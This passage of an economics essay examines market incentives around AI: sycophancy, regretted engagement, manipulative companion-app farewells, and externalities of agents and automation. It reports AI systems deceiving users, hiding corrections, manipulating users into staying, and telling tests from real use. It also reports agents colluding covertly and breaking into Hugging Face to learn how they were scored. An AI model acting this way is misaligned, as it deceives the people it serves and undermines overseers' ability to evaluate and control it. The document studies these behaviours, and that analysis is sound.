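| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

Between 2% and 8% of the questions count as failures because the model didn't give the correct position even at the start. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek's written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a correction, but the correction was missing from the reply. Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. But milder pressure matters too. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of Anthropic's conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the rest.

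### What the company knows

A woman who asks a chatbot about her marriage sees one confident reply. Unless she reads AI companies' research, she doesn't know that about a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships in the spring of 2026 were sycophantic. The company can compare her reply with the replies that thousands of other people got to similar questions, but she can't.

Companies can also study how a model is likely to behave before they release it. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often problems appeared. It also runs trials in which different users get different models. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update of April 2025 in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users whose chatbot suddenly began flattering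 them had to work out why for themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish much of what they find, including unflattering results. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than the previous version but slightly more often discouraging or moralising. It also reported that the model's internal activity seemed to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. OpenAI revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on that model's tests, to clarify that a model isn't shown to be reliable just because no failures were observed.

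The companies don't know some of these things either. Anthropic points out that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead of Claude. Doctors can learn more about the effects of their advice because they see some patients again.

### Reputation, tests and guarantees

Reputation is one way markets deal with hidden quality, and it works well if customers eventually discover bad quality and tell others. A coding assistant that breaks programs will soon get a bad reputation. But someone who is pleased with a chatbot's bad advice about his brother will recommend the chatbot.

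A company's reputation can also be a poor guide to a particular model. On a sycophancy test that OpenAI ran on its own models, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower scores are better). A customer who judged the newer model by the older one would have greatly overestimated its sycophancy.

Independent tests of particular models, such as the one by Tang and colleagues, are therefore a better remedy. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list from the independent evaluator METR, includes 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their task and engaged in deception. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models for cheating, and it describes its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor can miss cases.

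Such tests can separate good models from bad ones where there is a clear rule or a right answer. For personal advice, testers first have to decide which answers are too agreeable, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Testers also have to keep up with frequent new models, and they may test them through a different interface from the one customers use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in their consumer apps and through their developer interfaces. As its title indicates, sycophancy can differ between the two, so a score from the developer interface may not hold for the app.

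Another remedy is a warranty. The good firm in the tenancy example could promise $100 to any customer if its tool missed an unfair term in their agreement. It would pay out on 10% of sales, an average of $10 per sale, so it would still make $5 per sale at a price of $65. If the poor firm made the same promise, it would pay out an average of $70 per sale and lose $15, so buyers could trust whichever firm offered the warranty.

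But this works only if customers find out about the missed terms. If they discover only one in ten, the poor firm pays only $7 per sale and makes $48 by copying the promise, so buyers learn nothing from the warranty. Warranties are therefore better suited to software that visibly stops working than to advice.

Legal liability has the same weakness, since customers can sue only over harm they notice and can trace to the product. A man whose marriage ended after a chatbot had agreed with him for months would have to show that the marriage would otherwise have lasted. Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI over extreme cases, including reinforced delusions and a suicide. Such lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent disasters, but much less reason to prevent the small errors of judgement that Cheng and colleagues measured.

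### Which buyers use the information

A company that spends $10 million a year on AI can spend $100,000 testing models on its own work, which adds only 1% to its bill, and can hire people who understand the results. If an individual pays $20 a month and her time is worth $20 an hour, spending an hour reading test reports doubles the cost of her first month.

This might not matter much if careful and careless buyers use the same model, because the careful ones can protect the rest. If a bank refuses to buy a coding model that falsely reports bugs as fixed, the developer has a reason to correct it, and the correction also helps hobby programmers who never read about the fault. Careful buyers don't have to be a majority, as long as losing them would cost the developer more than the correction.

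Large buyers test models for what matters to them. A bank has no reason to check whether a model takes the user's side in family quarrels, and a software firm that sells to hospitals will care much more about whether it gets drug doses right. Individual users have the most to gain from a test of relationship advice, but none of them has enough at stake to pay for one.

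## Demand that customers regret

Better tests would help a customer who can't tell good advice from bad, but not a man who knowingly stays up for hours with a companion chatbot and regrets it the next day. His choice is a counterexample to the fourth premise of the argument for demand, that people choose what they would want on reflection. If he pays for those hours, the payment shows what he wanted at the time, but it is poor evidence that his life went better.

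Telling customers everything about the product would separate this problem from ignorance. A woman who learns that her chatbot has been flattering her may well drop it, in which case her problem was sycophancy she hadn't noticed. The man with the companion would carry on, because he already knows everything about the product. Some cases involve both problems. He may understand the product perfectly but be wrong about himself, because he is sure every night that he will stop at eleven, and no test report on the chatbot would correct that mistake.

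Habit, addiction and dependence mean different things for demand, though people often use the words interchangeably. A habit forms when using something makes a person more likely to use it again. Someone who checks every email with a chatbot has a habit, probably a harmless one. Addiction, in the everyday sense, is a habit that a person keeps up although it hurts him and he has tried to stop. Dependence means that a person would suffer if he lost the thing. A short-sighted man depends on his glasses and is glad to have them. Regret can come with any of these or with none, since a person can regret a single evening of use.

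### Rational addiction

Economists have a theory on which the man at midnight may be making no mistake at all. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict follows a consistent plan to get as much utility as he can over time. In their model, what a person gets out of a good depends partly on a stock, *S*, that his past use has built up. In its simplest form, the stock grows with his current use, *c*, and fades at some rate *d*:

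change in *S* = *c* − *d* × *S*

Past use of a harmful good makes a person worse off, but it also makes him value the next dose more. When he decides how much to use, he weighs the pleasure against what Becker and Murphy call the full price, which is the market price plus the money value of the future harm. He is potentially addicted if using more now would lead him to use more later. By that definition, people can be addicted to jogging and religion as well as to heroin.

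Critics had objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are already unhappy, for example after a divorce or a death, and would be unhappier still without the addiction. They saw smokers who say they want to quit but can't as no different from single people who say they want to marry but can't, and argued that both will act once they find a way that is worth the short-term loss.

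This is a good reason not to treat heavy use as a mistake in itself. A widower who talks to an AI companion for five hours a night may be lonely and attached to it and still be choosing well. If the company cut him off because five hours seemed too long, it might take away the best part of his day. But the model proves less than its name suggests. It allows for people who discount the future by any amount, so someone who gives no thought to next year still counts as rational. It also assumes that people stick to their plans.

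### Present bias

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, dropped the assumption about plans in 2001. Their smokers look ahead too, but give extra weight to whatever is happening now. If *U*₀ is utility today, *U*₁ is utility in the next period and so on, they judge a plan by

*U*₀ + β(δ*U*₁ + δ²*U*₂ + …)

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β, a number below 1, further reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. Tomorrow's pleasure gets full weight only when tomorrow comes, so the person may then abandon today's plan.

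Suppose a user gets 10 units of pleasure now from a session with an AI companion and loses 15 later, through missed sleep and neglected friends. She knows both figures. Let β be one half and δ be 1.

| How she judges the session | Pleasure | Later cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| At the moment of choice | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| With everything at full weight | 10 | 15 | −5 |

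If a unit is worth a dollar, she would pay up to $2.50 to start the session. The day before, she would have paid up to $2.50 for a lock to keep herself out. A company could sell her either one, depending on when it asked, and either sale would reveal a preference. If she buys the session from the company for $2, an economist who measures her benefit by her willingness to pay records a consumer surplus of 50 cents, but she ends up $7 worse off.

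Someone has to decide which of a smoker's judgements counts. Gruber and Köszegi choose the long-run one, because she would use it if she voted today on a tax that starts tomorrow. They call the harm she does to her later self an "internality", by analogy with an externality. They put the cost to the smoker at about $30 a pack in lost years of life, roughly 100 times the estimated cost to other people. Even a modest present bias would then justify an extra tax of at least a dollar a pack.

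Purchases alone may not show which theory is right. Gruber and Köszegi found that smokers cut down after a state announces a tax rise but before it takes effect. Both theories predict this, and the data weren't precise enough to separate them. Smokers' attempts to quit give better evidence. Some bet with other people that they will succeed, and in one study people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit. A person who sticks to his plans wouldn't need such penalties. Young smokers also seem to overestimate their chances of quitting. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of those had quit by then.

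### A benchmark from social media

If people are willing to restrict their own future choices, they probably regret some of what they demand. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for this in *Digital Addiction*. They ran the experiment in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults and six platforms, according to their later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026).

One intervention paid people for a while to use social media less. They kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media are habit-forming. The other let people set limits on their own future screen time. This reduced their use substantially, which suggests that they had been using more than they wanted. Participants also seemed to pay little attention to how habits form, and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated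 that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

That figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. It also implies that self-control problems don't explain the other 69% of use, so people might stand by most of their use, even on social media. For a designer, the average matters less than how designs differ. A feed that starts the next video automatically probably causes more regretted use than one that stops, so comparing the two by time spent would favour the wrong one.

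There is no good reason to expect the same percentage for AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet stops when the spreadsheet works. Companion apps are more like social media, because a conversation with a companion has no natural end. (Regretting one's own use is also different from wishing that a product didn't exist, which the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues have found among users of social media.)

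### Why longer sessions can mislead a designer

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, showed how a company could make its users worse off while trying to make them happy. They treat the user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the impulsive self likes a post or video, the user goes on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing what the impulsive self is like.

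Three properties of the content matter, along with the value *W* of whatever else the user could be doing. Each item is worth *v* on average while she still wants more. After each item, there is a probability *q* that she does still want more. And there is a probability *p* that the item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". They show that, as long as she visits at all,

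expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each line, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers the items she consumes after she has had enough. Suppose *v* is 1.4 and *W* is 1. Each wanted item then leaves her 0.4 better off, and each unwanted one leaves her 1 worse off.

| Design | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit to her |
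|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Holds her interest longer | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More moreish | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The second and third designs both lengthen the session from five items to six, but one makes her better off and the other halves her benefit. A company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart. If it makes its content steadily more moreish, sessions will grow to seven items, and if it goes any further, she will delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the design with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

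They assume that the company cares only about its users and earns nothing from longer sessions, so a non-profit could make the same mistake if it judged its chatbot by how long people talked to it. A user who doesn't foresee what her impulsive self will do could fare worse than in the table, since she might keep visiting even though each visit makes her worse off.

Suppose a chatbot starts ending its answers by hinting at a surprising fact it hasn't mentioned, and conversations get longer. Some users are glad they asked to hear the fact, while others only wanted the recipe they first asked for. Both groups type "yes", so that reply in the transcripts doesn't show which users were glad.

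### Goodbyes on companion apps

Some companion apps already use such hints. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had an AI model play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then announce that it was leaving, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty, some dangled a reason to stay, and some described physically holding the user back. None of the replies on the sixth app, Flourish, were manipulative.

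De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 Americans talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got a friendly farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average, while those whose chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say stayed 98. Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the difference. When the replies were pushier, people often wrote back because they were angry. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters said again that they were leaving.

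That closely resembles the "more moreish" design in the table. But the effect lasted only a minute or two, and nobody asked participants the next day whether they regretted staying. Customers may also punish manipulation. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, most of all when the chatbot was needy or coercive. However, the hint about one more thing, which kept people longest, drew negative reactions from only 4% of those who replied to it. Demand may therefore remove the clumsiest tactics but leave the most effective one in place.

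### Emotional use of ordinary chatbots

Most emotional use of AI happens on general chatbots rather than companion apps. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied ChatGPT in two linked studies. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies from people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. Most sampled users were neutral or had a task to do. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence.

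Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less social, even after allowing for where they started on these measures. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to talk, so people having a bad month may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all did any harm.

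In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the AI's design, which makes their trial more useful to a company deciding what to build. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

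After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet over the month, people with a warm version reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and they finished the trial wanting future AI companionship about 6 points more. Users rated the warm versions no more helpful, and the warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. So the warm versions increased demand for companionship without measurable benefit, even as users found them less appealing over time. A company that compared the two after a single conversation, as developers usually do when they train on people's preferences, would overestimate how much users would like the warm one a month later.

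Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether they came to like the AI more or less, and to want it more or less. Some 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But if people's ratings had drifted up or down at random, about a quarter of them would have fallen into each of the four groups. The comparison between versions is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when warm versions were combined with emotional topics.

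Newer research is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. This wasn't a trial, though, and people whose friendships were fading may have had more reason to keep chatting. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so it seems that many users can leave.

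Even when users say they are unhappy, it isn't always clear what they would change. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". This person seems to regret having no one else, and taking the chatbot away wouldn't help with that. Becker and Murphy had this kind of case in mind.

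On this evidence, most people probably don't regret most of their AI use, and the average harm from a warm chatbot looks close to zero. But averages can hide a small group of badly affected users, who may be the users a company least wants to lose. With 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT every week, a problem that affected one user in a thousand would affect 1.2 million people.

### The protests over GPT-4o

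In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

The protesters wanted GPT-4o, and some were willing to pay for it. But their distress doesn't show whether the model was good for them, since people suffer both when they lose a friend and when they give up cigarettes. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of the companion app Replika had reacted with something like grief when it removed erotic role-play. It would have been more informative to ask the protesters six months later whether they were glad of the time they had spent with GPT-4o. Altman suggested a different test that August, writing that it's bad if someone wants to use ChatGPT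 less and feels unable to.

### Lawsuits and California's law

The worst cases have reached the courts. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to make clear that the companion is a machine if a user might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind that user to take a break at least every three hours. These rules protect children and people in crisis but do little for an adult who merely stays up too late talking to a chatbot.

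### How the company charges

Suppose one more late-night session costs the company 10 cents in computing. If the user has a flat subscription, the company loses 10 cents, so it is better off if she goes to bed instead, as long as she still renews. If it charges 50 cents a session, it gains 40 cents. If it earns 30 cents by showing her ads, it gains 20 cents.

In this example, usage fees give the company the strongest reason to keep her talking, but they also give her a reason to stop. She pays the fee as she decides whether to continue, so she gives it its full weight, and in the earlier example a fee of more than $2.50 would have sent her to bed. Advertising rewards the company for the session and costs her no money, so it seems the most likely of the three to produce use that people regret. Flat subscriptions look safest, although heavy users may be more likely to renew, which would give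 a subscription business a reason to encourage heavy use too.

The companion apps only partly fit this reasoning. When De Freitas and colleagues studied them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, and their rates of manipulative goodbyes were 59%, 57% and 13.5%. Replika and Character.ai had no advertising, and their rates were 31% and 26.5%. Flourish, with a rate of zero, had neither advertising nor paid extras, but it is also a public benefit corporation that aims to promote users' wellness, so its purpose may matter more than how it charges, though six apps are too few to tell.

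In principle, a company could earn money by selling users a way to lock themselves out the next day. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that markets can do this well. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could sell a drug to relieve the pain. Likewise, if a companion app shuts a user out at eleven because she asked it to, she can download a rival five minutes later. A limit that covers her whole phone would work better, but no single app can offer that.

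### Whose judgement counts

A company that tried to protect people from their own choices could easily end up telling them what they don't want, as Abba Lerner's teacher did to him. Adults are entitled to waste an evening, and their calmer judgements aren't always wiser. A woman who planned to do her accounts but spent the night discussing Tolstoy with a chatbot may feel guilty in the morning and be glad a year later that she did it.

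Anthropic's constitution for Claude tries to avoid both mistakes by using the user's own standards. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it, but if the person has said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they "provide real positive value in our lives" and not out of compulsion.

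What a person would endorse is a better standard than time spent or a refusal to help. It also addresses much of the charge of paternalism, because the company doesn't have to decide how people should spend their time. But nobody can observe what a person would endorse. A model has to guess it from a conversation, and a company that profits from long conversations could easily convince itself that its users would approve of them.

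A company could check for regret by asking users the next day which parts of a conversation they would choose again. Suppose design A keeps people talking for 30 minutes an evening and design B for 40. In a random sample, users of A would choose 27 minutes again and regret 3, while users of B would choose 28 again and regret 12. B leads by 10 minutes on time spent, but by only 1 on minutes users would choose again. If a regretted minute does half as much harm as a good minute does good, A has the greater net benefit, equivalent to 25.5 good minutes against 22 for B.

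A company could also let people choose in advance. On Sunday, a user sets a time limit for Wednesday. On Wednesday she can override it, and on Thursday the company asks whether she is glad of what she did. If she overrides the limit and regrets it, her hasty decision conflicts with her calmer judgements before and after, so Wednesday's use is a poor guide to what she wants. If she is glad she overrode it, the limit was probably too strict. The surveys that ask how much people would accept to give up AI for a month, starting the next morning, already have some of this advantage, because people answer before they are tempted.

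The people with the most to regret may be the least likely to answer when a company asks. The company could pay for replies, or offer randomly chosen heavy users money to stop for a month and then see how many want to come back. It is harder to correct for the product changing the standard by which people judge it. After four weeks with a warm chatbot, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial were keener on AI companionship and more inclined to see the AI as a friend. Some of them would presumably have endorsed their use because those four weeks had changed their attitudes. So a company should also ask people what they want from a companion before they first use one, and take it seriously if their later answers shift towards what it sells.

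## Costs and benefits for third parties

A purchase can harm other people even if the customer knows exactly what she is buying and is still glad of it a year later. The fifth premise of the argument for demand is that this doesn't happen, or that the people harmed receive compensation. The $60 that Dee's café lost to Ana's fake reviews was an externality of this kind.

Suppose a shop pays $60 for an AI agent to collect competitors' prices from other websites. The shop values the service at $100 and the AI company spends $30 supplying it, so the shop gains $40 and the company gains $30. But there is a 1% chance that the agent will overload somebody's website and do $9,000 of damage, which is an expected loss of $90 to outsiders. Overall, the expected result is a net loss of $20.

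The company considers two new versions. One keeps trying when a website blocks it, which gives the shop more complete data. The other slows down when a website is overloaded.

| | Original | Persistent | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the shop | $100 | $130 | $90 |
| Price | $60 | $70 | $60 |
| Cost to supply | $30 | $30 | $35 |
| Gain to shop and company together | $70 | $100 | $55 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $90 | $180 | $10 |
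| Total | −$20 | −$80 | +$45 |

The shop and the company both like the persistent agent best and the careful one least, but the careful agent is best for everyone together and the persistent one is worst. A company that improved its agent by watching what customers pay would increase the combined loss from $20 to $80, while making its customers happier.

If all three versions did $90 of harm, the persistent one would still rank first, with a net total of $10. But harm is especially likely to vary with a quality like persistence, because an agent that gets past a block is often overriding the wishes of whoever put it there.

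### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe the same problem in terms of an AI system's goals. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone the system affects. (By "operator" they mean whoever creates and runs the system, not only a business that builds on another company's model.)

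In an example from Korinek and Balwit, Mark develops a recommender system to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation and does nothing. The system does what Mark wants, so only social alignment has failed. In a second version, Mark is dismayed to learn of the polarisation. The system and the harm are the same, but direct alignment has failed too, because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

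A shop will pay more for an agent that reliably does what the shop wants, so competition pushes companies to improve this kind of direct alignment. It gives them much less reason to stop agents from harming third parties on a customer's behalf. Progress on direct alignment can even make things worse for third parties, since an agent that follows every instruction well will also write better fake reviews of another business when told to.

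Social alignment requires some idea of what society wants, and people disagree. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI systems respect the rankings on which people broadly agree, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them. Larger groups tend to agree on less. Their examples of what humanity as a whole broadly agrees on include avoiding extinction and keeping people involved in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons. This gives a company that works for all of humanity firm guidance on some harms, but hardly any on how much polarisation is too much.

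### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

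Neither OpenAI nor any customer had asked for the attack, so direct alignment failed along with social alignment. Demand has some influence here because an agent that breaks into another company to learn its score might do something similar inside a customer's network, and customers will pay to avoid that. But they will pay mainly for their own protection. A fix that keeps agents out of customers' systems could satisfy them without keeping agents out of everyone else's.

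In November, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that an attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If such suits succeed, they can make a company pay for harm that its sales don't reflect.

### Prices as a restraint on AI agents

Prices might discourage one firm's AI agents from harming another firm. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models when they would do so and cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of such harm.

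Each firm in the model hands its AI capacity to an agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent diverts whatever amount *b* gives the highest value of

*m* × (profit from useful work) + *f(b)*

Here *f(b)* is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it, and *m* is the share of profit that people can expect to keep. The firm's owner knows what the agent values but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

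The agent also values profit, so prices can affect what it does. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, employees have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make each hour of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

Risk has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a common loss, which destroys part of everyone's output but leaves the agents' scores intact. If another hour of useful work would earn $10 and an agent values an hour of diversion at $9.80, the agent does the useful work. But if there is a 10% chance of losing half of all output, *m* is 0.95, so the useful hour is worth only $9.50 and the agent diverts it, which raises the risk further. The same economy can therefore settle into either little diversion and high profits or a lot of diversion and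 low profits.

Firms may also invest too much in AI. An owner who installs more capacity foresees what her own agent will do with it, but she ignores her small contribution to everyone's risk and the effect of that risk on other firms' agents. She also ignores that wages rise when all firms expand, which makes useful AI work less profitable and diversion more attractive. Under Pinter's conditions, people would be better off if all firms cut their capacity slightly.

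This result can reverse when there are two industries whose products people want to use together, such as software and devices. If device makers install more AI, their agents divert more, but the firms also produce more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so agents at software firms do more useful work and divert less. In Pinter's numerical example, this fall in diversion outweighs the rise among device makers, which means the market had invested too little in AI for devices. A small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

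This is a good argument against taxing AI capacity without looking at how industries affect one another, but it doesn't show how large the effects are. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible figures, and their central estimates, which are weak evidence, implied fairly low diversion and little extra risk for now. The restraint also depends on agents valuing their firm's profit. If METR is right about the motive at Hugging Face, it's hard to see how a change in wages would have stopped those agents.

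### Lost jobs and lower prices

AI will probably harm many more people by changing prices and wages than by breaking into their computers. For example, suppose a translator named Farah charges $500 per manual. If AI lets her competitors do the same work for $200, she has to match their price. She loses $300 per manual, but her clients save $300. If someone instead used AI to send her fake enquiries that wasted $300 of her time, no client would gain what she lost.

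Economists call the first kind of effect a pecuniary externality, because it works only through prices. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) sets out the traditional view that such effects don't cause inefficiency by themselves. When a price changes slightly, one side of the market gains what the other loses, and if prices correctly reflect costs, any change in what people buy or make has a negligible effect on welfare. Korinek and Balwit treat AI's effect on wages as a pecuniary externality. They think a system that creates a lot of value may well be worth having even if it displaces some jobs.

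A company that counted lost wages as a harm but ignored the matching savings would reject any tool that did someone's job well, along with most other useful inventions.

However, if Farah is poorer than her clients, welfare weights would count her $300 for more than theirs.

Price effects can also be inefficient when people have no way to insure against them. A few years ago, Farah might gladly have paid for a policy that would replace her income if AI undercut her, but she would have struggled to find anyone selling one. Lee and Zeckhauser, in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter When Contingent Claims Markets Are Incomplete*, made this exception to the traditional view in 1982. (A contingent claim is a contract that pays out if a particular event happens.)

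*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) models an effect on workers that firms don't consider when they decide how fast to automate. Displaced workers take time to move into new occupations and can't borrow much against what they will earn there, so they cut their spending sharply in the meantime. In the model, a government would slow automation even if it had no preference for equality. Doing so raises welfare by 4%, and it still helps considerably when social insurance is generous.

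Slowing automation hurts people too. In a model from Asriyan (2026), automating junior work shifts earnings to later in life, so fewer people enter careers that require experience, and workers end up worse off in the long run. But any policy that prevents this hurts at least some workers. For example, people who are already experienced gain from automation because they receive the higher senior wages without having lived on the lower junior ones.

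### The layoff trap

Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff with AI may reduce other firms' sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms therefore automate more than is good even for their owners.

In an example with seven identical firms, using figures in the same proportions as some of theirs, a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so a firm saves $70 by replacing her. She recovers $30 of her wages through a new job or benefits. She would have spent half of the other $70 on the seven firms' products, so they lose $35 in sales. The firms share that loss equally, so the one that replaced her loses only $5. It gains $65 overall, while the seven firms together gain only $35.

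Firms also have to pay to fit AI into their work. If the cost rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, each of the seven firms will automate 65% of its tasks, although each would earn more if they all automated 35%.

| Share of tasks automated | Change in a firm's profit, per task | Change in workers' income, per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 35% | +$6.13 | −$24.50 |
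| 65% | +$1.63 | −$45.50 |

Competition makes the problem worse. With 70 firms, each would bear only 50 cents of the $35, whereas a monopolist would bear all of it and stop at 35%. An agreement to hold back wouldn't last, because each firm earns more by automating, no matter what the others do. A universal basic income would help workers but leave the firms' incentives unchanged. A tax of $30 per automated task would bring the firms back to 35%.

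The result depends on how much of their lost wages displaced workers recover. If AI moved them into better-paid jobs, sales would rise and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this will happen, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses. They accept that the effect may be too small to detect if new jobs keep pace with automation.

A bigger weakness is that the firms in this basic model make as many goods as before and sell them at a lower price. Some of the revenue they lose is therefore a saving for buyers, much as Farah's loss was a saving for her clients. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count wages and profits but not that saving. Their model shows that workers and owners can both lose income, but not that society as a whole is worse off.

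### Products that people wish nobody had

A popular product can harm people who don't use it, by leaving them out of what everyone else is doing. Some of them then start using it to avoid being left out, so the company gains customers from the harm.

For *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They also asked students how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to deactivate, including themselves. Students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine what happened to their money and accounts.

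| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users need, to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users need, if the others have also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users would pay, for everyone to quit | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to quit alone, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit together. These answers are consistent if being without TikTok while others have it is $79 worse than nobody having it. A user may have perfect self-control and be right to use TikTok, given that everyone else does. But a standard estimate of consumer surplus would count the $55 as a benefit, even though much of it is relief from a harm that TikTok's popularity causes.

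*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) found that only 5% of students wanted a world without the navigation app Maps, so they didn't simply dislike apps. It's less clear how many were trapped into using an app they would rather didn't exist. When money was at stake, 60% of TikTok's users put a negative value on its existence, but only 33% said in a survey that they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%. Students are also not typical users, and those who volunteer for such a study may be even less typical. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study.

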